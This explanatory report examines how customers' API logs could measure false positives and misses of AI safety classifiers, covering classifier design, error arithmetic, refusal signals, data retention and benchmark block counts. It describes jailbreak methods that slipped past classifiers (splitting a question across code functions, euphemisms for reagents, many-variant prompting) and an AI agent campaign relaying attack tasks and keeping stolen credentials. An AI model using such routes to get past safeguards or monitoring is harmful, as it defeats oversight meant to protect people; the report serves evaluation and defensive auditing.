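# What customers' traffic logs can show about errors in AI safeguards

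## What are AI safeguards, and what counts as an error?

AI safeguards are the measures AI companies use to try to keep people from doing serious harm with their models. The strongest models can find software flaws that experts have missed and can help with laboratory work on viruses, so companies train them to decline some requests, restrict certain versions to vetted users, and search past activity for signs of abuse. They also run classifiers, which are smaller automatic systems that check during a conversation whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted category.

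Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, such as a patient asking what a lab result means, and sometimes let through harmful ones, such as a cleverly worded request for malware. Almost all the figures on how often this happens come from the AI companies. But customers, meaning the businesses, research groups and developers that send requests to the models, can keep their own traffic logs, which record the requests, the answers and any sign that a safeguard acted. Whether those logs could yield credible figures depends first on how a classifier works and what counts as an error.

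### How a classifier screens a request

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has described its classifiers in two technical papers. In the first, *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that specify which subjects are permitted (explaining high-school chemistry) and which are restricted (purifying restricted chemicals). They used a language model without safety training to generate example requests and answers of both kinds. They then created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained two classifiers on the resulting examples.

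The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, and after each token (a word or piece of a word) it scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a set threshold, the answer stops there. The company cannot take back text that the user has already seen, so the classifier has to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful from the part produced so far.

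Screening requests and answers with separate classifiers let some attacks through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it, and others who had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". In such exchanges, the request or the answer can look harmless on its own. The researchers therefore built a classifier that reads both together. It used about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers, so they split the screening into two stages to reduce the compute needed.

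The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. It needs so little extra computing that it can run on all traffic. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) determines whether the system refuses. Cunningham and colleagues tested this in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month in December 2025, scoring live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, so roughly 99 in 100 of the escalated exchanges would have gone through. A false alarm from the probe uses a little more computing, and the user never notices. A miss is worse, because the classifier, which needs more computing,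 never reads the exchange. For this reason, in an earlier version of the cascade, the researchers set the first threshold so that it escalated the vast majority of the attacks they had on file.

After a high score, the system may refuse the request, cut the answer off partway, or pass the request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. All three are blocks, because the customer does not get a full answer from the model it asked for. Anthropic chose fallbacks for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Requests that the classifiers assigned to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor) went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A flag, by contrast, is an alert after the fact about a pattern of activity, for a person at the company to review.

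Someone has to choose the threshold, and a lower one stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Only a better classifier improves both results together. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks in a test set while false alarms stayed under fixed limits. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness without much regard for such limits, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Improved classifiers for the same subjects reduced that to about 1.74%, partly through better training and partly through the choice of thresholds.

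Anthropic faced the same trade-off again in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Four outcomes and three measures

A request is either harmful or not, and the safeguard either blocks it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a company handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

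| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 (correct) | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 (false positives) | 994,005 (correct) | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block, here 4,995 out of 999,000, or 0.5%. The false-discovery proportion is the share of blocked requests that are harmless, 4,995 out of 5,945, or 84%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards catch, 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. A harmful request that gets an answer but is flagged later still counts as caught, so a false negative is a harmful request that the safeguards neither block nor flag. A harmless request that is flagged also counts as a false positive.

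This imaginary classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 200, and about five of every six blocks it makes are mistakes. An AI company could correctly quote the first figure and a customer the second, and they would seem to contradict each other. The two figures differ so much because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of the million requests were harmful instead of 1,000, the same classifier's false-discovery proportion would rise to 98%.

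Companies more often publish a block rate, which is blocks divided by all requests (0.59% in the example). It mixes the right blocks with the wrong ones:

block rate = (harmful share × sensitivity) + (harmless share × false-positive rate)

If the classifier is more likely to block harmful requests than harmless ones, the false-positive rate is at most the block rate, and fairly close to it when harmful requests are rare. The block rate gives no information about sensitivity, because a classifier that blocked 5,945 harmless requests and no harmful ones would have the same block rate.

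### Harmful by whose measure?

Someone has to decide which requests were harmful before any of this arithmetic can be done. Anthropic uses four categories. For biology, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists them as clearly harmful content, dual-use content (which has both beneficial and harmful uses that are hard to separate), a "safety margin" of content that is very likely harmless, and clearly harmless content. The classifier is meant to allow only clearly harmless content and whatever else the company decides to leave outside the margin.

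Anthropic has a similar list for cybersecurity. Ransomware is prohibited. Exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a specialist tries to break into a system to find its weak points, are high-risk dual use, and Fable 5's classifiers should block them too. Scanning publicly reachable systems is low-risk dual use, a category that overlaps considerably with the safety margin. Debugging, patching and reading logs are benign.

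Anthropic's biology post defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope. Its later example is a very low-risk request inside the safety margin, which the company blocks on purpose. A block can therefore be both intended and, in the company's own terms, a false positive. Under this scheme, a block on dual-use work is intended and is not a false positive, even if the person asking is innocent.

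We can judge whether a classifier made an error by three standards. The first is whether it did what the company's written policy called for. The second is whether an answer would have made serious harm more likely. The third is whether the block stopped a customer's legitimate work.

A virologist at a vaccine company might ask Fable 5 about growing the virus that her vaccine targets. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, so this is an ordinary question for her. Blocking it is correct under the policy, because virology is on the list of dual-use subjects that Fable 5 passes to a weaker model, but wrong given her purpose. Whether the block is correct by actual risk depends on who she is and what she will do with the reply. The text of the request doesn't show either, since someone planning a weapon could send the same words. Anthropic makes the same point about penetration testing,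 saying that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorization.

Whether a missed request counts as an error also depends on the standard used. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Under the policy, this was a safeguard failure. Anthropic then tested other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. On that evidence, an attacker would have gained nothing from the bypass, and Anthropic placed the case in its safety margin. Anthropic was assessing a failure of its own safeguard, but others can at least check its assessment. The disagreement had high stakes, as the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the report,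 and Anthropic suspended access for all users for over two weeks.

Policies also change. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then allowed most everyday health questions in an August 2026 update. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 said the new model would allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code but still block them in compiled programs. A block that was correct in June can therefore be an error in September. Adjudication, a qualified person's judgement of whether a request was harmful or harmless, means little unless that person states the standard they used and, if that standard is the policy, its date.

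### What the companies publish

Anthropic has put three headline figures on how often its classifiers get in the way.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percentage points, Sharma and colleagues | Extra refusals with the classifiers on, compared with the same model without them | 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai |
| 0.05%, Cunningham and colleagues | Queries that the two-stage system marked for refusal | All queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
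| Under 5%, Anthropic at the launch of Fable 5 | Sessions with at least one fallback | All Fable 5 sessions |

None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because each includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. They also use different units (conversations, queries and sessions).

The 0.38-point rise amounts to 19 conversations in 5,000. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the rise was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, as expected of classifiers aimed at chemical weapons.

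A year later, Cunningham and colleagues cite the figure as a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic, although the original figure was an increase in the refusal rate. They compare it with their own rate of 0.05%. Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents the difference as an 87% drop in refusals "on harmless queries", although the paper's denominator is all queries. This second discrepancy matters little, because if one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system stopped 95% of those, the false-positive rate would still be about 0.04%.

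The comparison is less reliable. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues give a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their version of the previous-generation system, with rules covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. Against that rate, the drop is a little under a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system cost less to run and resisted attacks better.

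The Fable 5 figure is even looser. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, it includes genuine blocks, so it is an upper limit on total disruption. It also cannot be converted into a rate per request, because a session may hold one question or hundreds of steps by an automated agent, and a session with one fallback counts the same as a session with fifty. A bigger problem is that the figure is an average across all users. An accounting firm might never see a fallback while a biology laboratory sees one in nearly every session, and both would be consistent with "less than 5%".

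The closest thing to a false-positive rate is in the Fable 5.1 system card. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how much of that work the classifiers blocked. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5's, but more than Claude Opus 5's. The test uses the right denominator, harmless sessions, but it covers only defensive cybersecurity work, and both the policy and the grader were Anthropic's own.

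The published figures for false negatives come from tests. In 2025 Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts against Claude; 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, a sensitivity of about 95% against those particular prompts. Real attackers adapt, as the company saw when it opened a demonstration system to the public the same month. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question.

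Results from later tests look better. Cunningham and colleagues counted one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts by hired attackers, and Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity examples. But such tests cannot measure the share of real users' harmful requests that gets through. Measuring it would require finding the requests that the safeguards missed, and a request missed by every safeguard produces no alert for the company to count.

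OpenAI's published figures can't be used to rank its safeguards against Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor. It also warns that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity, but does not estimate how often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the error rates in the company's evaluations of difficult conversations from real use are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI ran those evaluations on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards used with it in service. They therefore measure what the model has learned to refuse, while Anthropic's 95% measures a model and its classifiers together.

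### Why look to customers?

An AI company has an interest in showing that its safeguards are strict and cause little inconvenience. It also chooses the unit, the denominator and the policy that defines an error. The history of the 0.38 figure is reason enough to want a second source, even without suspecting bad faith.

Public complaints are another source of evidence about errors, and there are plenty of them. When Fable 5 came out, SC Media reported that cybersecurity researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, were publicly describing blocks on benign tasks. Such reports show that wrongful blocks happen, but not how often, because people seldom post about requests that went through. Outsiders can also send a model a batch of test questions and count the blocks, but this gives a rate only for the questions they chose.

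Customers have records of their real requests, both allowed and blocked, so they have the totals needed to calculate error rates. They also have information that no classifier can get from the text of a request. A hospital can establish that a question about a lethal dose came from its poison-control desk, and a security firm has the contract in which its client agreed to the test. Anthropic itself says that the difference between legitimate and harmful use depends on this context.

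Customers do not see a classifier's scores. A business whose only users are its own staff may also go years without a harmful request, so its logs can show much more about wrongful blocks than about misses. But it can count a block only if the block leaves some trace in its records.

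## What does a customer see when a safeguard acts, and who keeps the records?

Most businesses use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Each answer comes with a few machine-readable fields, such as the name of the model and the reason it stopped writing. If the AI company reports its blocks in those fields, a customer can save the fields and count blocks without reading any conversations.

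### The refusal signal in Anthropic's API

In Anthropic's API, the stop reason field can show a customer that a safeguard has acted. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values. Most are routine, such as those for when the model has finished its answer, reached a length limit, or is waiting for a tool's result. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the API returns the value "refusal" when a classifier intervenes while the answer is being sent to the user, and a second field gives the policy category and a written explanation.

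The category shows which kind of classifier acted. spokes-wiki's *Claude API* (2026), a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's documentation, lists four categories as of June: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, and attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the development of competing models, so anyone auditing safety errors should count those blocks separately.

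A block is easy to overlook because it returns HTTP 200, the web's ordinary code for success. Monitoring tools that look only for error codes will miss blocks even if the classifiers stopped hundreds of requests. Conversely, Anthropic's API returns an error, code 400, when an organization requests Fable 5 without the required data retention switched on. That error shouldn't count as a block because no classifier has judged the request.

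Fallbacks can also cause miscounting. Anthropic tells API developers to read the details of a refusal and have their software resend the request to a fallback model. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries, includes a field for a recommended model and a code that refunds part of the cost of the retry. One question from a user can therefore produce two records, a refusal from Fable 5 and a normal answer from an older model. A customer that saves only the final answer has no record of the block, and one that saves both records without linking them will count two requests instead of one.

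A block can also affect the rest of the conversation. In a code example from Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the customer's software resets the conversation after a refusal, so the model starts again without the earlier messages. In agents that Anthropic hosts, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, which could stall an overnight job. The same documentation includes a test string that triggers a refusal. Customers can use it to check that their logs record blocks, as long as they exclude the test requests when counting blocks.

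### Telling a block from the model's own refusal

A model can also decline a request because it was trained to. It then writes a sentence or two of apology and finishes normally, with the same stop reason as a helpful answer. Anthropic distinguishes these refusals from blocks in its guidance on cybersecurity safeguards, where it warns customers to expect both "model refusals and classifier blocks" during security work that it allows.

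An AI company can reduce wrongful blocks by moving a threshold or retraining a small classifier, but a model that declines too often needs different training. In Anthropic's own tests, researchers could compare the same model with and without its classifiers. A customer can't switch the classifiers off, so it has to rely on the signals to tell a classifier's block from a model's refusal.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google use different names for them. The table gives the forms in those three companies' 2025 documentation next to Anthropic's.

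| Service | A classifier or filter stopped it | The model itself declined |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Stop reason "refusal", usually with a category | Normal ending; the refusal is in the text |
| OpenAI API | Finish reason "content_filter" | Normal ending; the refusal is in the text or in a separate "refusal" field |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Error 400 with the code "content_filter" for a request; finish reason "content_filter" for an answer | As for OpenAI |
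| Google's Gemini API | A block reason for a request; a finish reason such as "SAFETY" for an answer | Normal ending; the refusal is in the text |

OpenAI's "refusal" field holds the model's own refusal, while Anthropic's "refusal" stop reason marks a classifier's block. A study that pooled both companies' logs and matched fields by name would mix the two up. Anthropic's list of stop reasons describes the value loosely, as "Claude declined to respond". The policy category is better evidence that a classifier acted, though the API does not always supply one.

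Counting the model's own refusals takes more work because someone has to read the answers or have a language model sort them. Partial refusals are hard to sort because a model may, for example, answer four parts of a question and leave out the fifth without mentioning it.

### Recording a verdict without blocking

Azure and Gemini can return ratings as well as a decision on whether to block. Azure's main filters rate each request and answer as safe, low, medium or high in severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, Azure blocks content rated medium or high. Gemini similarly rates the probability of harm in each category. If Azure's filter fails or takes too long, the request can go through with an error note in the filter results. An audit has to leave such requests out because the filter never screened them.

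Microsoft also offers an "annotate only" mode, in which the filter returns its verdict but blocks nothing. Customers need Microsoft's approval to use this mode for the main categories. A crisis helpline might use a model to summarize messages from callers, many of which mention self-harm. With the default settings, the filter could block some of the summaries that counsellors most need. In annotate-only mode, the counsellors get every summary, and the log records which ones the filter would have blocked.

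This suits an audit because the customer sees the complete answer to each request that the filter would have blocked, and can judge whether it would have done any harm. Users don't rephrase the question or give up, as they might after a block, so the log records what they would ordinarily ask. The filter also rates every request, so the customer can work out from one set of records how many it would block at each severity level. Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic worked on the same principle, but only Anthropic saw the scores.

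This mode also lets harmful answers through, so it is suitable only where the customer trusts its users or has another safeguard in place. Findings from this mode also apply only to the filter that produced them. Azure's four main categories don't include dual-use virology or exploit writing, the subjects behind most of the complaints about Fable 5. None of Anthropic's seven stop reasons marks a request that a classifier would have stopped but let through, or shows how close an allowed request came to the threshold.

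### Safeguards that leave no trace

Sometimes a safeguard changes an answer without notifying the customer. According to press reports, Fable 5 at launch changed how it handled some requests about AI development, about 0.03% of traffic, without telling users. A customer would have received a normal-looking answer and logged the request as a success.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Three Stakeholders, One Safeguard Update* describes an update on 11 June 2026 in which Anthropic made the fallback visible and added machine-readable refusal codes to the API. The third-party notes list a category for competing-model development, which fits the requests in the press reports. After the update, safeguards continued to block legitimate requests from developers. The update came two days after Anthropic's retention rule for the new models took effect and one day before Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5,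 so the gap affects only a few days of logs.

Like the company's other averages, the 0.03% figure may not be close to a particular customer's rate. A group training its own language models may have sent many such requests, and its log would then be misleading about the work that mattered to it. Customers have no good way to find silent changes afterwards. They could send the same questions to several models and look for unexpectedly weak answers, but a weak answer can have many causes, and at 0.03% an average customer would have to compare thousands of pairs of answers to find a silent change.

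Flags can be just as hard to see, because a flag comes after the answer and so doesn't appear in the stop reason. Whether the customer learns of it depends on who stores the conversations and who reviews them, and both changed during 2026.

### Who stores the conversations

Until June 2026, a business with sensitive data could ask for zero data retention on any of Anthropic's API models. Under such an agreement, Anthropic stores no prompts or answers after it has returned the answer, but it keeps the classifiers' results so that it can enforce its usage policy. The customer had the conversations but saw the classifiers' results only when something was blocked, so neither side had a complete record. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a further exception that lets the company keep the text for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session.

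On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Fable 5 and for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without Fable's additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. In one technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. A system that discards each request after reading it can't recognize the series.

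Under this rule, no one at Anthropic could read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Eligible customers could also see audit logs of access and use their own encryption keys. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, the customer creates the key in its own cloud account and can withdraw Anthropic's access to it. But Anthropic's reviewers decided whether a flag was a false positive, usually without knowing the customer's business.

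It was less clear where retained data went when customers used the models through Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several companies. Securosis, a security research firm, pointed out that AWS said the data was shared with Anthropic and left AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic's support article said it stayed in AWS. InfoQ (2026) advised customers who had switched on data sharing in the three days before the suspension to restore the old setting. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now matches Anthropic's account, stating that AWS stores and processes the data and does not share it with outside model providers.

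OpenAI proposed a different arrangement on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety systems for zero-retention customers had the same problem of judging each interaction by itself. It previews Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for misuse across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's staff would never see the content.

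Under OpenAI's current developer documentation, customers who combine zero retention with this system must set up storage that they control. The documentation also describes a separate option called Private Retention, and OpenAI reserves the right to make some models ineligible for zero retention. For an audit, the contents of the safety signal matter most. A customer could check a signal that includes the type of misuse and the requests involved, but not a bare risk score. The white paper that OpenAI promised would be the natural place to define the signal.

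Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 businesses, many of them in regulated industries that had found the 30-day rule hard to accept. The conversations stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of them. Flags go to the customer, whose staff may already be cleared to read privileged legal files or drug-safety reports. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

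Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate choices, so two businesses that use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may have different arrangements. According to Anthropic, none of these choices changes how the model behaves. If so, a study could compare block rates between customers with and without the system. Anthropic's batch-processing service does not accept new jobs under the zero-retention version. A customer that wanted to replay thousands of old requests to see whether a newer classifier still blocked them would have to send them one at a time.

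### From flags to verdicts

Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. When the monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The customer's security team collects the report from the company's cloud storage or through an API, and can feed it into their existing software for tracking security alerts. The team then has to look up the conversations in its own storage to find out what happened.

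The monitoring looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs that someone has stolen an employee's login, and signs that an agent has gone beyond what its user wanted. Pogorelec mentions an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each step could look harmless on its own.

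*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and then tells Anthropic what it found. These reports could become a valuable source of data on false positives, because the reviewers know who sent the requests and why, and they can give a verdict without handing over any text. Anthropic gives clearing false positives as one reason for having a person look at flags.

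The value of customers' verdicts depends on the options they have for reporting them. Suppose a security firm's tester uses Claude to break into a client's network with login details the client supplied. The monitoring flags the activity for stolen credentials, and the firm's reviewer finds a signed contract covering the test. If the only choices are "misuse" and "benign", the reviewer will pick "benign". That hides that the system correctly recognized an attack and was missing only the contract. A flag on a harmless spreadsheet would get the same verdict, although it points to a different fault. A useful form would separate activity the monitoring misread from activity it read correctly but someone had authorized, and would include an option for cases the reviewer can't settle.

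These verdicts apply to flags, which an audit should count separately from real-time blocks. Dividing the harmless flags by all reviewed flags gives the false-discovery proportion for the monitoring. It gives no information about the classifier that cut off the answer to a biologist's question, because that classifier evaluates a single exchange while the monitoring evaluates a pattern. If a user hits three blocks in one session and the monitoring then flags the repeated attempts, adding the blocks and the flag together would count one event four times.

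If customers report their verdicts only to Anthropic, only Anthropic will have the full set. For anyone else to calculate a combined figure, customers would have to keep copies of their verdicts and be free to share them, which their contracts may restrict. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, so a pooled study might also need the cloud providers' cooperation.

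Bedrock customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection. AWS plans to let them use their own storage and keys.

### What a log needs to contain

A customer's own software has to log requests and answers as they are sent and received, because the customer can't rely on the AI company or the cloud provider to keep these records. Anthropic says its Compliance API, which lets businesses export records of how their staff use Claude, does not supply prompts or answers for the developer platform. AWS recommends tracking rejection rates and how often content filters act, but logging on Bedrock is off until the customer turns it on. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards stores conversations for monitoring over a rolling window, which may be too short for an audit covering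 a year.

The following fields are about the least that an audit can work with.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Time | When the software sent the request, with the time zone |
| Request ID | The identifier from the API and, for a retry, the identifier of the first attempt |
| Model | The model requested and the model that answered |
| Safeguard version | The classifier's version if the company gives one; otherwise the date of the policy in force, any filter settings and the customer's access level |
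| Signal | The stop reason, category and error code exactly as received, with later flags in a separate column |
| Topic | The customer's own label for the subject, on allowed requests as well as blocked ones |
| Outcome | Full answer, partial answer, fallback answer or none, and what the user did next |

The safeguard version is the hardest of these to determine. In a log that records only "Fable 5", the months before and after the June and August changes to its safeguards would look like the same system. Anthropic also lets approved customers do more security work than others, and on its API an administrator assigns that access workspace by workspace. The classifiers may therefore block a request from one team and allow the same request from another team at the same customer.

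Each log entry also needs a reference to the full conversation, because nobody can tell from a stop reason alone whether a block was correct. Storing the conversations separately, under tighter access controls, lets analysts count blocks without opening confidential material. Only the people who judge the blocks need access to both the log and the conversations.

Customers are most likely to neglect the topic field, because the API supplies a category for blocked requests and they may assume this is enough. But a laboratory that finds 40 blocks in the biology category doesn't know whether it sent 50 biology questions that month or 50,000.

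## How can logs show how often harmless requests are blocked?

Most public evidence of wrongful blocks comes from users' complaints, which leave out the requests that went through.

### What users have reported

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, report faults on a public GitHub page. By The Register's count, reports there of harmless requests blocked under Anthropic's usage policy rose from two or three a month to more than 30 in April 2026, around the release of Claude Opus 4.7. *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, SC Media's summary of that story, gives examples including prompts in Russian, computational work on protein structures and cybersecurity teaching material.

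Cursor, a code editor that offers several companies' models, received complaints too. One thread on its forum, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), describes blocks on requests to change a setting from true to false and to write "Hello, world!". The user supplied a request ID, which should let Anthropic look up the case, but named both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 in the model field. In another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply on Cursor's behalf confirms "a lot of false positives on legit code". Cursor passes on requests from many users, so it might have been able to use its logs to count these false positives.

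The best-known case dates from 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed issue 66657 on the Claude Code page. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes his account of a session in which he typed only "hello!" and the classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. The trigger was probably text that Claude Code sends with every request, including the names of connected data sources, rather than the greeting. *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (Hyrax, 2026) reports that Famulare saw the fallback in six sessions in a row and traced it to this text. One of his sources had "Global_Burden_of_Disease" in its name, which could look like epidemiology to a biology classifier.

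Other cases from the same week are less well documented. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, posted on X that the word "cancer" triggered the biology safeguard. Claburn also lists a GitHub report that a request to edit a security architect's résumé was blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and getting a fallback.

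OpenAI's users have filed similar reports about Codex, its coding agent. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan counts at least ten between April and July 2026, including issue 19738 (routine system administration) and issue 32468 (authorized defensive work on the user's own code). On 9 July OpenAI changed the instructions for Guardian, a component that reviews the agent's actions, and on 13 July reversed the change. Vaughan writes that Guardian had been mistaking ordinary uploads to private code repositories for data theft. OpenAI's release notes, as he quotes them, mention only "a prompting regression". Users of Google's Gemini have also complained, for instance about an immediate block on a 300,000-token codebase in January 2026.

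A single case can prove a lot if others can reproduce it. Famulare's case shows that the classifier can act on a session even when the user has asked for nothing harmful, and six repeats make a passing glitch unlikely. An engineer could test his explanation by disconnecting the data sources and typing "hello!" again. But the case can't show how many other users have the problem, since few connect a disease database to a coding agent.

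A count of complaints can't be turned into an error rate. Thirty complaints in a month might reflect 30 wrongful blocks or 30,000, because most people who are blocked probably rephrase the question or give up. The count also rises when a product gains users or when a news story prompts people to complain. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users, enough for even a very low error rate to produce steady complaints. Drug regulators have the same problem with reports of side effects.

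### Blocks counted in benchmark runs

Several groups have counted blocks while testing models for other reasons, and they know how many requests they sent. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation company Patronus AI gave 20 models 1,632 tasks. In each task, the model had to predict what a computer environment would return after an action, such as a database query or a move in a text game. The researchers logged the stop reason of every answer and found 3,696 blocks, all on four Claude models: 80.2% of tasks for Fable 5, 64.0% for Opus 5, 41.4% for Opus 5.5 and 40.9% for Fable 5.1. In 99.4% of the blocks, the stated reason was restricted cybersecurity content.

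Other groups could copy much of this design. Saban and colleagues counted blocks using only the stop reason, not apologetic wording, and they sent each task once, retrying only after technical failures or missing answers. The design's weakness is that nobody judged the blocked tasks one by one. Most of the blocked tasks were probably harmless, because the actions ran in test environments and the team checked a sample of 200 tasks for harmful content. But Anthropic's stated reason for a block names only a policy area, and the researchers could not tell what in a task had set off the classifier.

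Medical questions produced a similar pattern in July. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which are in the style of US medical licensing exams. It refused 99.4% of those in RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses from a list of symptoms. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of either set. These figures include both blocks and refusals in the model's own words, but on RareBench every refusal was a block.

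The researchers also resent the 1,115 refused RareBench cases in plainer words, without the instruction to act as a clinical support system. Only 104 (9.3%) got an answer. Their explanation for the RareBench refusals is less well supported. They report that refusal depended on the type of disease, with rates between 48.8% and 99.7% for four groups of cases under the original wording. But those rates imply 1,011 refusals in 1,115 cases, which are the totals for the second wording. The groups therefore seem to differ in how often rewording helped, since Fable 5 refused nearly every case at first.

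In September, LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks in 10,552 runs. The safeguards nearly always blocked work on pathogens and never blocked tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. The block rate also depended on the program that connected the model to its tools. On one benchmark, the safeguards blocked 49.3% of runs with Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tasks, most blocks came partway through the work, typically after the model had run four commands, so a log of only the opening questions would not show what caused them.

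These rates don't carry over from one kind of work to another. In Saban and colleagues' tests, the safeguards blocked Fable 5.1 half as often as Fable 5. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a set of puzzles hidden in stories, found the opposite. Safeguards blocked 585 of 600 attempts for Fable 5.1 and 206 for Fable 5. The form of the puzzle also mattered, since Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in a formal version but answered some of the prose versions. For Fable 5 alone, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects outside results from June in which the share blocked ranges from about 8% of tasks on a broad index to nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

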